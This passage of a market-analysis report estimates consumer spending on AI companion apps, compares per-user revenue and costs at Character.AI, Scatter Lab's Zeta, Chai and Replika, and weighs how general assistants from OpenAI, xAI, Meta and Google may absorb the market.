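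| Before fees, all Zeta | $47 million | $14 million | $1.42 |
| After fees, 85% Zeta | $40 million | $17 million | $1.51 |
| After fees, all Zeta | $47 million | $24 million | $1.72 |

App store data seem to miss between a sixth and a half of Zeta's revenue, assuming the store estimate is accurate. Much of the missing revenue probably comes from web payments. DigitalToday reports that Zeta's website passed a million monthly visitors at the end of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of people using both the app and the website rose 157% from a year earlier, about twice the growth in app-only users.

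Store data can miss a larger share of revenue when an app depends on advertising. *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025) estimates that Character.AI's store revenue passed $1 million a month after fees in August 2025, or about $1.4 million before fees. The company's advertising revenue later reached $2.5 million a month, so store data would have shown well under half of its total revenue.

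### What each user pays

Ariel's estimate is also close to the $1.39 million a month that Character.AI's roughly 139,000 subscribers would pay at the list price. The match is partly luck, since the two numbers probably come from different months and some people subscribe on the web. Still, it suggests that the tracker's figure is the right order of magnitude.

Multiplying Character.AI's 0.7% paying share by its $120 yearly payment gives about 85 cents a year per monthly user. At that rate, $920 million in revenue would require over a billion users, so most of the market must earn more per user.

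Zeta earns far more. It had 6 million registered accounts worldwide in March 2026, and store spending at the first half's rate comes to $66 million a year, or $11 per account. No published figure shows what share of accounts pay or how much each one spends. The core chat is free and unlimited, and Zeta charges for extras such as illustrations of a scene, so some users may pay much more than the price of a standard subscription. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*, reports that Zeta and its Korean rival Crack decided to limit teenagers' spending to 100,000 won a month, about $66. If 1.4% of accounts spent that much every month, they would account for all of Zeta's store spending.

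Companion revenue has grown much faster than the number of users, according to 이's June report. That growth isn't enough to infer, as the report does, that a very high proportion of emotional conversations turn into payments. A few heavy spenders can raise the average while almost everyone else pays nothing, as at Character.AI.

User counts are at least as uncertain as revenue. The same report gives Zeta 4.02 million monthly active users in South Korea in February 2026, but *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (이, 2026) cites an average of 1.29 million for the first half, from the analytics service Mobile Index. Any figure for revenue per active user in Korea could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

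### Where the money comes from

The United States is the largest source of companion revenue. It supplied more than half of Character.AI's store revenue, by Ariel's estimate, compared with about a third of spending on all apps in the second quarter of 2026. DigitalToday also describes the category's revenue as centred on the United States, with PolyBuzz and Chai ahead of Zeta in the world ranking.

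Japan is growing fastest among the markets with published figures, at least for Zeta. The app's Japanese revenue rose 691% in a year, and its revenue per user there passed $10. In 2026 Japan overtook South Korea as Zeta's biggest source of downloads. South Korea produces many successful apps for a country its size. Zeta and Lovey Dovey were both in the top seven by revenue in the first quarter, and three of the top ten apps by revenue growth were Korean.

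Downloads are a poor guide to spending on companion apps. By July 2025, people had downloaded these apps 220 million times and spent $221 million in them, about a dollar per download. Character.AI had a quarter of the downloads but only about 7% of the spending, after adding store fees back to its revenue. Dootchi, a Chinese-made companion app, passed 4 million downloads within three months, and its strongest markets were Latin America and the United States. It relies on advertising as well as subscriptions, so store data will understate its income.

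The split between romance and general roleplay is harder to measure because the categories overlap. A user of Zeta or PolyBuzz may start a fantasy story and later begin a romance with one of its characters, but a tracker has to put each app in one category. If Appfigures and Sensor Tower were tracking the same market, romantic and adult apps would account for 45% to 64% of store spending in the first half of 2026, depending on whether Appfigures' total is before or after fees.

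Qian and colleagues estimated that companion platforms received 1.1 to 2.2 billion web visits a month in early 2025. Most of these are visits to ChatGPT and other general assistants, multiplied by the same assumed companionship shares used for their revenue. Without the assistants, about 300 million visits remain, roughly 30% of them to romantic and sexual sites. In Britain, dedicated companion sites had about 12 million monthly visits. Including the assistants raises the estimate to between 46 and 91 million, compared with 67 million web visits to Instagram, though most people use Instagram through its app.

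Almost nothing is known about how much the romantic sites earn. If they earned 85 cents a year for each of their 29 million monthly visitors, as Character.AI does, they would take in about $25 million a year. At Zeta's $11, they would take in about $320 million. Some of those visitors surely use several sites, and others pay through an app that the trackers already count.

### Compared with dating apps, games and ChatGPT

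Companion apps are still a small consumer category. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, reported revenue of about $3.5 billion for 2024, nearly four times what users are likely to spend on all companion apps through the app stores in 2026. Ariel calls Character.AI "a real threat to dating apps", but users spent only about $1 million a month on it, so it threatened to take people's attention rather than Match's sales. Sensor Tower found that time spent in companion apps rose while the use of dating apps fell. Newborn Town (2026), a Hong Kong-listed social entertainment company, had revenue of $607 million in the first half of 2026, well above the $365 million that users spent on companion apps.

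Users spent $81.8 billion on mobile games in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Apps beat games in mobile spend for the first time*. That is about 90 times what they will likely spend on companion apps in 2026. But spending on games is falling. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports that it fell 4.5% year over year in the second quarter, to $19.2 billion.

ChatGPT took in $3.4 billion through the app stores in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025*. The 60% share implies that it earned about $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, six to seven times as much as all companion apps combined. Both figures leave out web subscriptions, and ChatGPT's covers every use of the app. In the third quarter, ChatGPT passed TikTok to become the highest-earning app in the world, according to 吳's *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026).

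Companion apps' share of in-app spending is growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026 they took 0.34% of the total, which was $43.5 billion according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Global IAP revenue hits $43.5B in Q1 2026*. If August was a typical month of the third quarter, they took about 0.6% of that quarter's $45 billion.

### A baseline for 2026

The last months of 2026 are the hardest to estimate because the three highest-earning apps of the first quarter have disappeared from Apple's store. PolyBuzz disappeared around October 15 and Chai about a week later, and Scatter Lab announced on November 7 that new users could no longer download Zeta on iPhones. Zeta had about 9% of store spending in the first half, so if the first-quarter ranking held, the three apps had at least 25%. Apple was tightening its rules on AI content at the time, but according to 이's November report, no one has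 confirmed whether Apple removed the apps.

Revenue shouldn't collapse at once, because people who already have Zeta can keep using it, and in-app purchases and renewals still work. New iPhone users can only sign up on the web, where the trackers can't measure what they pay. Measured spending could therefore fall in 2027 while actual spending holds steady or rises, and a forecaster who relied on store data alone would mistake the shift to web payments for a shrinking market.

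If monthly store spending stays at August's level until October and then drops by a third, the year's total is about $860 million. If it keeps rising as it did from January to August, the total is about $1 billion. The rest of the range depends on what the stores miss:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store spending | $0.86 billion | $0.92 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Web payments and advertising of the same apps | None | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
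| Romantic sites outside the stores | $0.03 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion |

The low case adds no web or advertising income, which amounts to assuming that Sensor Tower's estimates are too high by about as much as the apps earn outside the stores. The high case applies Zeta's largest ratio, $1.72 for every dollar of store spending, to every app. All three cases exclude general assistants and China's Android stores.

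The choice of tracker affects the estimate more than any of these adjustments. If Appfigures' lower figure were right for the whole category, not just romantic and adult apps, store spending in 2026 would be only about $400 million to $600 million, even with Sensor Tower's growth in the second half. The baseline uses Sensor Tower because its definition is closer to the full range of dedicated companion apps and its monthly and quarterly figures agree with each other. That agreement doesn't show that the figures are accurate, and Zeta is the only large companion app with both company revenue and a store estimate for the same six months.

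## What it costs to run a companion app, and who makes a profit

In August 2026 Character.AI earned about 44 cents per monthly user and spent more than $1.10 on each. Two months later it filed for bankruptcy. Scatter Lab, the company behind Zeta, earns 2.5 to 3 times as much per user and makes a small profit, though its costs per user are probably similar.

### Income and costs for one user

An app's monthly margin on one user is:

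**margin = payments × (1 − store fee) + advertising − messages × inference cost per message − other costs**

Users pay for subscriptions or for bundles of virtual currency (coins or tokens), which they spend on messages, pictures or gifts for a character. The examples below assume an app store fee of 30%, though a company that sells subscriptions on its own website avoids most of it. Other costs include marketing, moderation, salaries and legal fees. When a user sends twice as many messages, the inference cost for that user about doubles, but legal costs hardly change.

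Some messages also cost more than others. To write a reply, a language model processes the new message along with the character's persona, its stored memories and the recent conversation. The more history the developer includes, the more each reply costs, unless the developer saves and reuses earlier computation. Voice and pictures usually cost more than text.

Text-only chat can be very cheap to run. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* that Character.AI handled over a billion queries a day. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the company's spending on computing at $56.1 million from January through August 2026. These figures imply a cost of about 23 cents per 1,000 messages. The true inference cost was lower if some of that money went on training models, and higher if users sent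 fewer messages as the year went on.

At that cost, the $6.99 left from a $9.99 subscription after the store fee covers about 30,000 messages a month, or 1,000 a day. Almost nobody sends that many. A flat subscription becomes risky with a more expensive model. At a tenth of a cent per message, $6.99 covers only about 7,000 messages a month, or 230 a day, and someone who talks to a companion all evening can send that many. These users are also the most likely to subscribe, because unlimited chat is worth most to them.

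Charging for each message or picture in virtual currency removes this risk, because income rises with cost. After a 30% store fee, the developer makes money on any message priced above about 1.4 times its inference cost, however many the user sends.

### A worked example

Suppose an app has a light user who sends 10 messages a day, a regular user who sends 50 and a heavy user who sends 300. Over a 30-day month they send 300, 1,500 and 9,000 messages. Inference costs 0.1 cents per message, about four times Character.AI's average, and other costs come to 50 cents per user.

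Users pay $9.99 a month under the subscription model and 0.3 cents per message under the virtual-currency model. Advertising brings in 0.04 cents per message, or 40% of the inference cost. That is slightly better than at Character.AI, where August's advertising revenue equalled about 36% of an average month's computing bill. The subscription and virtual-currency prices are illustrative.

| Payment model | Light user | Regular user | Heavy user |
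|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $6.19 | $4.99 | −$2.51 |
| Subscription, inference cost halved | $6.34 | $5.74 | $1.99 |
| Advertising | −$0.68 | −$1.40 | −$5.90 |
| Advertising, inference cost halved | −$0.53 | −$0.65 | −$1.40 |
| Virtual currency | −$0.17 | $1.15 | $9.40 |
| Virtual currency, inference cost halved | −$0.02 | $1.90 | $13.90 |

The subscription earns the most from people who hardly use the app and loses money on anyone who sends more than about 6,500 messages a month. Halving the inference cost doubles that limit, which makes the heavy user profitable. With virtual currency, the heavy user is by far the most profitable customer, but would have to spend $27 a month, and many people would send fewer messages if each one cost money. Advertising loses money on every user, even at half the inference cost, because each message costs more than it earns from ads.

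The subscription rows include only paying users. Most users of a free app don't pay, so subscribers have to cover their costs. If everyone in the example were a regular user and free users saw no advertising, 29% would have to subscribe for the app to break even. If inference cost half as much, the share would fall to 18%. Real apps combine sources of revenue to help cover the cost of free users. Zeta, for instance, charges only for extras, while Character.AI added advertising to its subscriptions in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

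Halving the inference cost is a realistic assumption, since Sacra reports that Character.AI did it in January 2026 with an optimisation that doubled how much text its hardware could process. But the total bill may fall much less if people use the app more. Character.AI's monthly computing cost per user fell only 15%, from about 69 cents in 2024 to 58 cents in 2026. The cost per minute fell by nearly half, but average use rose from 75 to 120 minutes a day over roughly the same period, which seems to have offset most of the saving. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 bill included training the company's own models and the two averages may not measure time in the same way.

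### What Character.AI earned and spent

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, the company had about 12 million monthly users, revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 and an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month. Its costs in August were therefore about $13.3 million to $14.3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits from January through August.

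| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising, August | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Computing, January–August average | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August average | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| All other costs (the remainder) | About $4 million to $5 million | $0.32 to $0.40 |
| Operating loss | $8 million to $9 million | $0.67 to $0.75 |

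The last cost row is approximate because it is one month's total minus eight-month averages. This amount has to cover marketing, moderation contractors, lawyers and any store fees the company counts as a cost.

August's subscription revenue of $2.8 million is equivalent to about 280,000 people paying the full $9.99. That is 2.3% of monthly users, compared with 0.7% in older figures. At that rate, subscriptions bring in $2.80 a year per user, more than three times the earlier estimate of 85 cents. If the $2.8 million was counted after store fees, the paying share was higher, up to 3.3%.

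Even so, far too few people paid for the company to break even. With August's costs and advertising, about 13% of users would have had to subscribe at full price through the app stores.

### From a $1 billion valuation to a $32 million sale

In March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion. The company had a large audience at the time but very little income. Its subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024, and its computing cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year.

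The company lost about a fifth of its staff, including the founders, in Google's licensing deal that August, according to Capital Brief's account of a Financial Times interview with the new chief executive, Perella. He said training the most advanced models had become "insanely expensive" and the company had enough money for the next 18 months. Most of Google's $2.7 billion can't have stayed in the business, since spending even $25 million a month for 18 months would use only $450 million.

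Character.AI stopped developing its own models and adapted open ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others. Its computing costs fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and $7 million in 2026. By August 2025 the company was considering a sale or new funding, according to Sacra. It had 20 million monthly users in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The declaration's figure of 12 million is 40% lower.

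Character.AI had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, enough for about seven months at its latest rate of loss, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney ahead of bankruptcy sale* (Rijo, 2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debt at more than $50 million. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Disney also hired 66 of the 86 employees but didn't want the app, which Character.AI planned to wind down if nobody else made a workable offer.

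Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed an agreement on November 16 to buy the Character.ai app for $10 million (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). It then won the bankruptcy auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, and the sale includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The buyer is a new company that belongs to a venture fund, Octave Fund I (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

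The winning bid is about 3% of the 2023 valuation and half of one year's revenue at August's rate. The low price makes sense because the app loses more than that in four months. A new owner that kept August's revenue and halved computing costs again would have about $1.8 million a month left for everything else, which is less than the old company spent on salaries alone. The buyer therefore needs a much smaller staff, higher revenue per user, or both.

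### Why Character.AI failed

The company has blamed lawsuits, regulators and the cost of its technology. Press reports also cite the ban on minors, copyright claims and the loss of its founders. Some of these explanations can be tested against the company's financial accounts.

Character.AI admitted that its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, Koebler reports, and its finances support this. Computing and salaries averaged $9.5 million a month in 2026, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The company would have lost about $4 million in its best month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, marketing or moderation. Insurers also reimbursed some of its legal settlements, according to the court papers that Rijo describes.

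Lawsuits probably mattered more through their effect on funding. Character.AI depended on outside money, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators put investors off. OpenAI and Anthropic also needed new investment to cover their costs and kept getting it, while Meta and Google can pay for chatbots out of their advertising profits. Without the lawsuits, Character.AI might have found enough money to keep running for another year or two while it cut costs. Whether that would have been enough depends on how quickly it could have increased revenue, which had more than doubled since July 2025 if Sacra's estimate for that month is right.

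The effect of the ban on minors is harder to assess. Most users were between 13 and 25 in 2024. The company began restricting under-18s from open-ended chat in October 2025 and later removed their access altogether. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18. That figure leaves out other countries and teenagers who lied about their age, but it includes accounts that nobody was using. The ban could therefore explain most of the loss of 8 million monthly users or only a small part of it. The declaration gives no date for the 12 million figure, so it may even predate the ban.

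The ban may still have reduced the monthly loss. An average user brought in 44 cents and cost 58 cents in computing, so the company saved 14 cents for each one who left. Teenagers probably paid less than average, which would make the saving larger. Total revenue reached its highest level after the ban. But the company gave up future growth, since some of those teenagers would have become paying adults.

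Of the possible causes, Disney's copyright complaint has the least evidence behind it. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. Losing popular characters could drive fans away, but there are no published figures for how many people used them or how many left.

Character's finances improved around the time its founders left. Computing costs fell by about half between 2024 and 2026, and subscription revenue more than quadrupled between January 2024 and August 2026. The founders' departure may have hurt the company in the longer run, because relying on open models makes it harder to offer anything rivals can't copy. According to Bot Mutiny, many employees also quit after they "began questioning Character's long-term viability", though these departures seem to be as much a result of the company's problems as a cause.

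That leaves high costs and low payments from users as possible explanations for Character.AI's loss. Either could contribute to it, so the best way to separate them is to compare Character.AI with a company that made a profit.

### Companies that earn more per user

Scatter Lab made an operating profit of 5.2 billion won (about $3.4 million) on revenue of 70.9 billion won in the first half of 2026, a margin of about 7%. It had reported three profitable quarters in a row by July 2025, when its quarterly sales were about a seventh of their 2026 level.

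Scatter Lab spent about $7.3 million a month in total, roughly half of what Character.AI spent, but Character.AI served many more people. Scatter Lab's costs come to about $1.20 a month for each of Zeta's 6 million registered accounts, slightly more than Character.AI's costs per monthly user. The gap per active user is probably larger, because some of Zeta's registered users must have stopped using it.

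Scatter Lab and Character.AI differ most in revenue per user. Scatter Lab took in about $1.31 a month per Zeta account, or $1.11 if 15% of its revenue came from other products. At those rates, Character.AI would have earned $13 million to $16 million a month from its 12 million users, enough to break even or make a profit.

Character.AI failed mainly because its users brought in too little money for the computing they used. They might not have paid more even if the company had charged as Zeta does. Character.AI's users were young and spread around the world, and many had come because the chat was free. Zeta earns most of its money in South Korea and Japan, where people may be more willing to spend on character games.

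Two other companies seem to earn about as much per user as Scatter Lab, though neither has published a profit figure:

| Company | Monthly revenue | Users | Revenue per user per month | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, August 2026 | $5.3 million | 12 million monthly | $0.44 | Loss of $8 million to $9 million a month |
| Scatter Lab, first half of 2026 | $7.8 million | 6 million registered with Zeta | $1.11 to $1.31 | Profit of about $0.6 million a month |
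| Chai, July 2026 | $8.3 million (company claim) | About 6 million monthly (Sacra) | $1.39 | Not published |
| Replika | $2.0 million to $2.5 million (Sacra) | About 2 million monthly (Sacra) | $1.00 to $1.25 | Not published |

Chai AI claimed annualised revenue of $100 million in a July 2026 press release. The figure is plausible, because Chai ranked above Zeta in store revenue early in the year, and Zeta's store sales alone were about $5.5 million a month. The estimate of $1.39 in revenue per user is less certain, because Sacra's estimate of Chai's audience is probably older than the revenue claim. If the audience has since grown, revenue per user is lower.

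According to Sacra, Chai sells tokens and runs its own model, tuned for roleplay. Replika sells only subscriptions. Both can apparently earn more than a dollar a month per user, so a company doesn't need virtual currency to do better than Character.AI. Sacra estimates that Replika's yearly revenue is nearly the same as Character.AI's was in mid-2025, with a tenth of the users. Replika also has fewer free conversations to pay for because its audience is smaller, but without financial accounts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it makes a profit.

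Chai's claim also predates the app's disappearance from Apple's store in October. If the app can't return, Chai will have to replace departing iPhone subscribers through its website or Android, and $100 million a year may have been its peak.

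## Dedicated apps, general assistants and consolidation

No company dominates the market for dedicated companion apps. A few dozen apps earn most of the money, but the leaders change quickly, and the third-largest in early 2026 had only about 9% of app store spending. The market for general assistants is much more concentrated, with ChatGPT receiving roughly 60% of spending on generative AI apps. A forecast to 2036 therefore depends less on which companion app leads than on whether people move to general assistants for companionship, which may bring in little extra revenue.

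### How concentrated the market is

About 34 apps, the top tenth of the category, earned 89% of its revenue in mid-2025, but no single app has a dominant share. Zeta earned about $33 million, or 20%, of the $162.8 million that Appfigures tracked in romantic and adult apps in the first half of 2026. If Appfigures counted only what developers keep, Zeta's share is closer to 14%. Chai's claimed revenue of $8.3 million a month would be about a tenth of Sensor Tower's broader total for companion apps.

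Appetizer Mobile reports that 128 of the 337 apps had launched in 2025, a pace of more than 200 a year. EMARKETER's *AI companions present big potential—but bigger risks—to advertisers* instead puts the total number of companion apps at 128 in 2025, up from 16 in 2022. The two sources agree if EMARKETER's figures are launches per year, in which case launches rose at least eightfold in three years. Despite the crowding, revenue per download doubled to $1.18 in 2025, according to Landes in *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream*.

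Turnover among the leading companion apps is fast but not complete. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and in mid-2025 Appetizer Mobile listed it among the popular apps, along with Replika, PolyBuzz and Chai. In the first quarter of 2026, PolyBuzz and Chai were still among the top three apps by store revenue, along with Zeta. By mid-November, new iPhone users could no longer download any of those three, and Character.AI was in bankruptcy.

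### What draws users to a few large products

After a year of conversation, a companion has a record of the user's family, worries and private jokes. A user who moves to a rival has to start again, a loss that economists call a switching cost. Attachment raises this cost, because even a better product is a different character from the one the user is fond of.

Companies build products around users' attachment to their companions. Ruchica S notes in *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* that Replika promises "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection" on its Ultra plan and also charges for relationship status. The first agreement to buy Character.AI's app depended on transferring users' chats without asking for their consent again, which suggests that the buyer thought the app was worth much less without the chats.

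Switching costs are probably lower for people who use many characters. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes Replika as closer to a paid companion and Character.AI as closer to a social entertainment network, where many users want to try dozens of characters before they pay. Someone who starts a new story every week loses little by starting the next one in another app. Even strong attachment doesn't always tie a user to a company, because the company can break that attachment with a single update. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its users kept their accounts and chat histories but still felt they had lost someone.

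Compliance costs favour large companies because much of the work is the same for any number of users. If age checks, moderation and legal advice cost $500,000 a year, that would be about 0.5% of Scatter Lab's yearly revenue at its 2026 rate, but about eleven times what the average app outside the top tenth earned in 2025. Small developers can avoid some of these costs by ignoring the rules, at least until a regulator or an app store notices them.

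Large companies can also run their hardware more efficiently, and they don't need companionship to pay for itself. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer characters at a loss to keep people using their other products. At Character.AI's computing cost of 58 cents per user per month, Meta could serve 100 million people for about $700 million a year, which is three-quarters of what users will probably spend on all dedicated apps through the app stores in 2026. Meta would need to earn back $7 a year from each person through advertising or purchases, while an independent app has to earn that from the companion itself, plus enough to cover its other costs.

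### What keeps small apps in business

A developer no longer needs to train a model to start a companion app. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and adapt it for roleplay. Character.AI itself switched to such models. Using them makes it cheap to enter the market, but it also makes a successful app easier to copy.

People can also run an open-weight model on their own computer with free chat software. This takes a fairly powerful machine and some patience, but conversations stay private, no company can change the character's personality, and no app store can remove it. Local use produces no subscription or advertising revenue and doesn't appear in app store data, so if it grows, companionship use could rise while the measured market stays flat.

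Users' tastes also vary. Zeta is built around illustrated character fiction and earns most of its money in South Korea and Japan. Ruchica S describes Indian services that offer conversation in Hindi, cultural familiarity and cheaper subscriptions. A general assistant can speak Korean, Japanese and Hindi, but it usually has one default personality, which its maker has to keep acceptable to schools and employers as well as to people who want to role-play with fictional characters.

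Adult content gives small apps their clearest protection, because most large companies avoid it. Romantic and adult apps accounted for about half of companion spending in the app stores in early 2026, if the two trackers' figures are comparable. How long this protection lasts depends on the large companies' policies.

### What the large companies offer and refuse

**OpenAI** chief executive Sam Altman announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, but the company delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that some employees doubted the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors worried that any commercial gain might not justify the damage to its reputation. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on sexually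 explicit conversations and emotional attachment.

App-store revenue supports the investors' point about money. Depending on the tracker, ChatGPT takes two to five months to earn as much through the app stores as all dedicated companion apps earn there in a year. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. At the same time, OpenAI was tightening its rules for teenagers. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company would try to enrol all young users in that mode automatically.

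**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, made the opposite choice in July 2025, when it gave paying Grok subscribers animated companions, including Ani, a possessive anime girlfriend who becomes sexually explicit. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that the characters change as the user builds a "relationship" with them. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, which draws on interviews with former employees, connects the sexual material to a push for popularity. Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

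Herald Business reports that two former employees told the technology publication The Information that adult use made up more than half of Grok's traffic. Gruber (2026) quotes the original article, in which the figure includes pornographic images and videos as well as adult roleplay chats. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many people use Grok as a companion, since some people who generate images may never talk to Ani.

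Grok's daily downloads roughly doubled to nearly a million around the turn of the year, and its market share rose from 12.0% in December 2025 to 15.2% in January 2026, according to the newsletter Big Technology. Grok's companions had been available for months by then, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. About 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with about half of ChatGPT's, so a sexualised product may also have narrowed Grok's audience.

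xAI paid for this policy in other ways. Several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations after it produced sexual images of minors, and some engineers left after the company assigned them to work on Ani, according to Herald Business. The company has since put effort into a different kind of persistent character. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes agents that carry on working between conversations. The examples have human names such as Kenny and Justin, but they draft introductions and sort receipts.

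**Meta** lets users create AI characters on its platforms. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built versions for them. Adults kept access. The pause followed reports of sexual conversations between the characters and teenagers. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* says Reuters had found an internal policy that permitted "sensual" conversations with minors.

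Meta's larger project is Muse, a personal agent that it launched in September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes Muse as a helper for schedules, shopping and long-term goals that people can message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta doesn't present it as a companion, but *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that it is free and that users name it and connect it to their Facebook and Instagram profiles. Muse can therefore start with years of personal information that a new companion app would have to gather through conversation.

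More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse agent in six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Zeta had 6 million accounts worldwide two years after its launch. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people confide in Muse, or how many opened it only once. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps. If he is right, Meta could afford to offer companionship for free.

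**Google** has been more cautious. Its 2024 deal with Character.AI did not include the app or its users, and Google's rules for generative AI prohibit content made for sexual gratification. **Microsoft** spun off XiaoIce as a separate company in 2020. In October 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, said the company would not build a service for simulated erotica.

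Of these five companies, only xAI has embraced sexual companions. The other four could change their minds, as OpenAI has already done twice. The pressure to do so would grow with the market, because a $10 billion business is harder to turn down than a $1 billion one.

### App stores and payment processors

Apple and Google decide which companion apps their stores offer. The makers of PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta can now reach new iPhone users only through their websites.

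The stores' age ratings have not closely reflected sexual content. In January 2026, months after Ani appeared, Apple's store still rated Grok as suitable for 13-year-olds, and Google's rated it for teenagers. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, judged Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". Stores may find it harder to remove an assistant with many other uses than an app that offers only characters. If they treat assistants more leniently, their rules will help large companies even when the two kinds of product offer the same content.

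Removing apps can also make room for new ones. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore and Zhao (2025) found 14 newcomers in their ranking of mobile apps after app stores cracked down on ChatGPT imitations. They credit the crackdown with giving more original apps a chance. A rule against sexual companions could similarly help friendship and fantasy apps.

A company that moves to the web avoids the app store's fee and content rules, but it still needs someone to process card payments. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies. Adult companion sites face the same risk. They can turn to specialist processors or cryptocurrency, but fewer people would pay because of higher fees and a more awkward checkout.

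### Toys, wearables and robots

Devices are still a minor part of the market. The start-up Friend sells a wearable companion for a single payment of $99 to $129, according to *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*, and pays for the AI out of that price. If $49 is left after making and shipping each device, that would cover seven years of use at Character.AI's monthly computing cost per user. If a device that listens all day costs $3 a month to run, the $49 would last only 16 months, and after that the company would lose more money the longer an owner kept using the device.

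Muse Charm, Meta's first device for talking to Muse, went on sale on December 3, 2026 (*Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse*, 2026), so there are no sales figures yet. Meta doesn't need to make a profit on the device alone.

Physical companions can reach a mass market, but so far a low price has helped sales much more than sophisticated technology. Sony sold about 150,000 of its original AIBO robot dogs between 1999 and 2006, at roughly $2,000 each, while Bandai has shipped more than 100 million Tamagotchi at ordinary toy prices. Robots that need motors, sensors and repairs will probably remain too expensive to change the market total much before 2030.

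### Two theses about the next three years

The absorption thesis is that general assistants will take over companionship and leave little separate market. Most companionship use already happens on general assistants. They cost the user nothing extra, remember more each year, and are already on the user's phone when they feel lonely. Large companies are also building agents, such as Muse and Grok Bot, that stay with a user between conversations, a feature that used to distinguish companion apps. A separate $9.99 subscription becomes hard to justify if the assistant that books someone's holiday also remembers that they dread travelling alone.

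One objection is that people may not want the same system to handle their work email and their love life. Hutchinson raises the related problem that Muse requires people to trust Meta with even more personal information. Privacy worries have rarely kept people off Meta's products, though, so this objection seems stronger for sexual roleplay than for ordinary emotional support.

According to the entertainment thesis, dedicated apps will last as a form of interactive fiction, closer to games than to friendship. People still buy games when their phones come with free ones, and they don't expect last year's most popular game to remain the leader. Zeta fits this description well. It offers conversation for free, sells illustrations and other extras, and makes a profit. Entertainment was also the most common purpose among companion users in Elon University's survey.

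Character.AI is the obvious counterexample because it had a huge entertainment audience and lost money on it. Its failure is stronger evidence against free chat with few paying users than against entertainment. Even if the thesis is right about the product, it could be wrong about who profits. Disney hired most of Character.AI's staff and licensed some of its technology, and a company that owns famous characters may not need an independent app to sell conversations with them.

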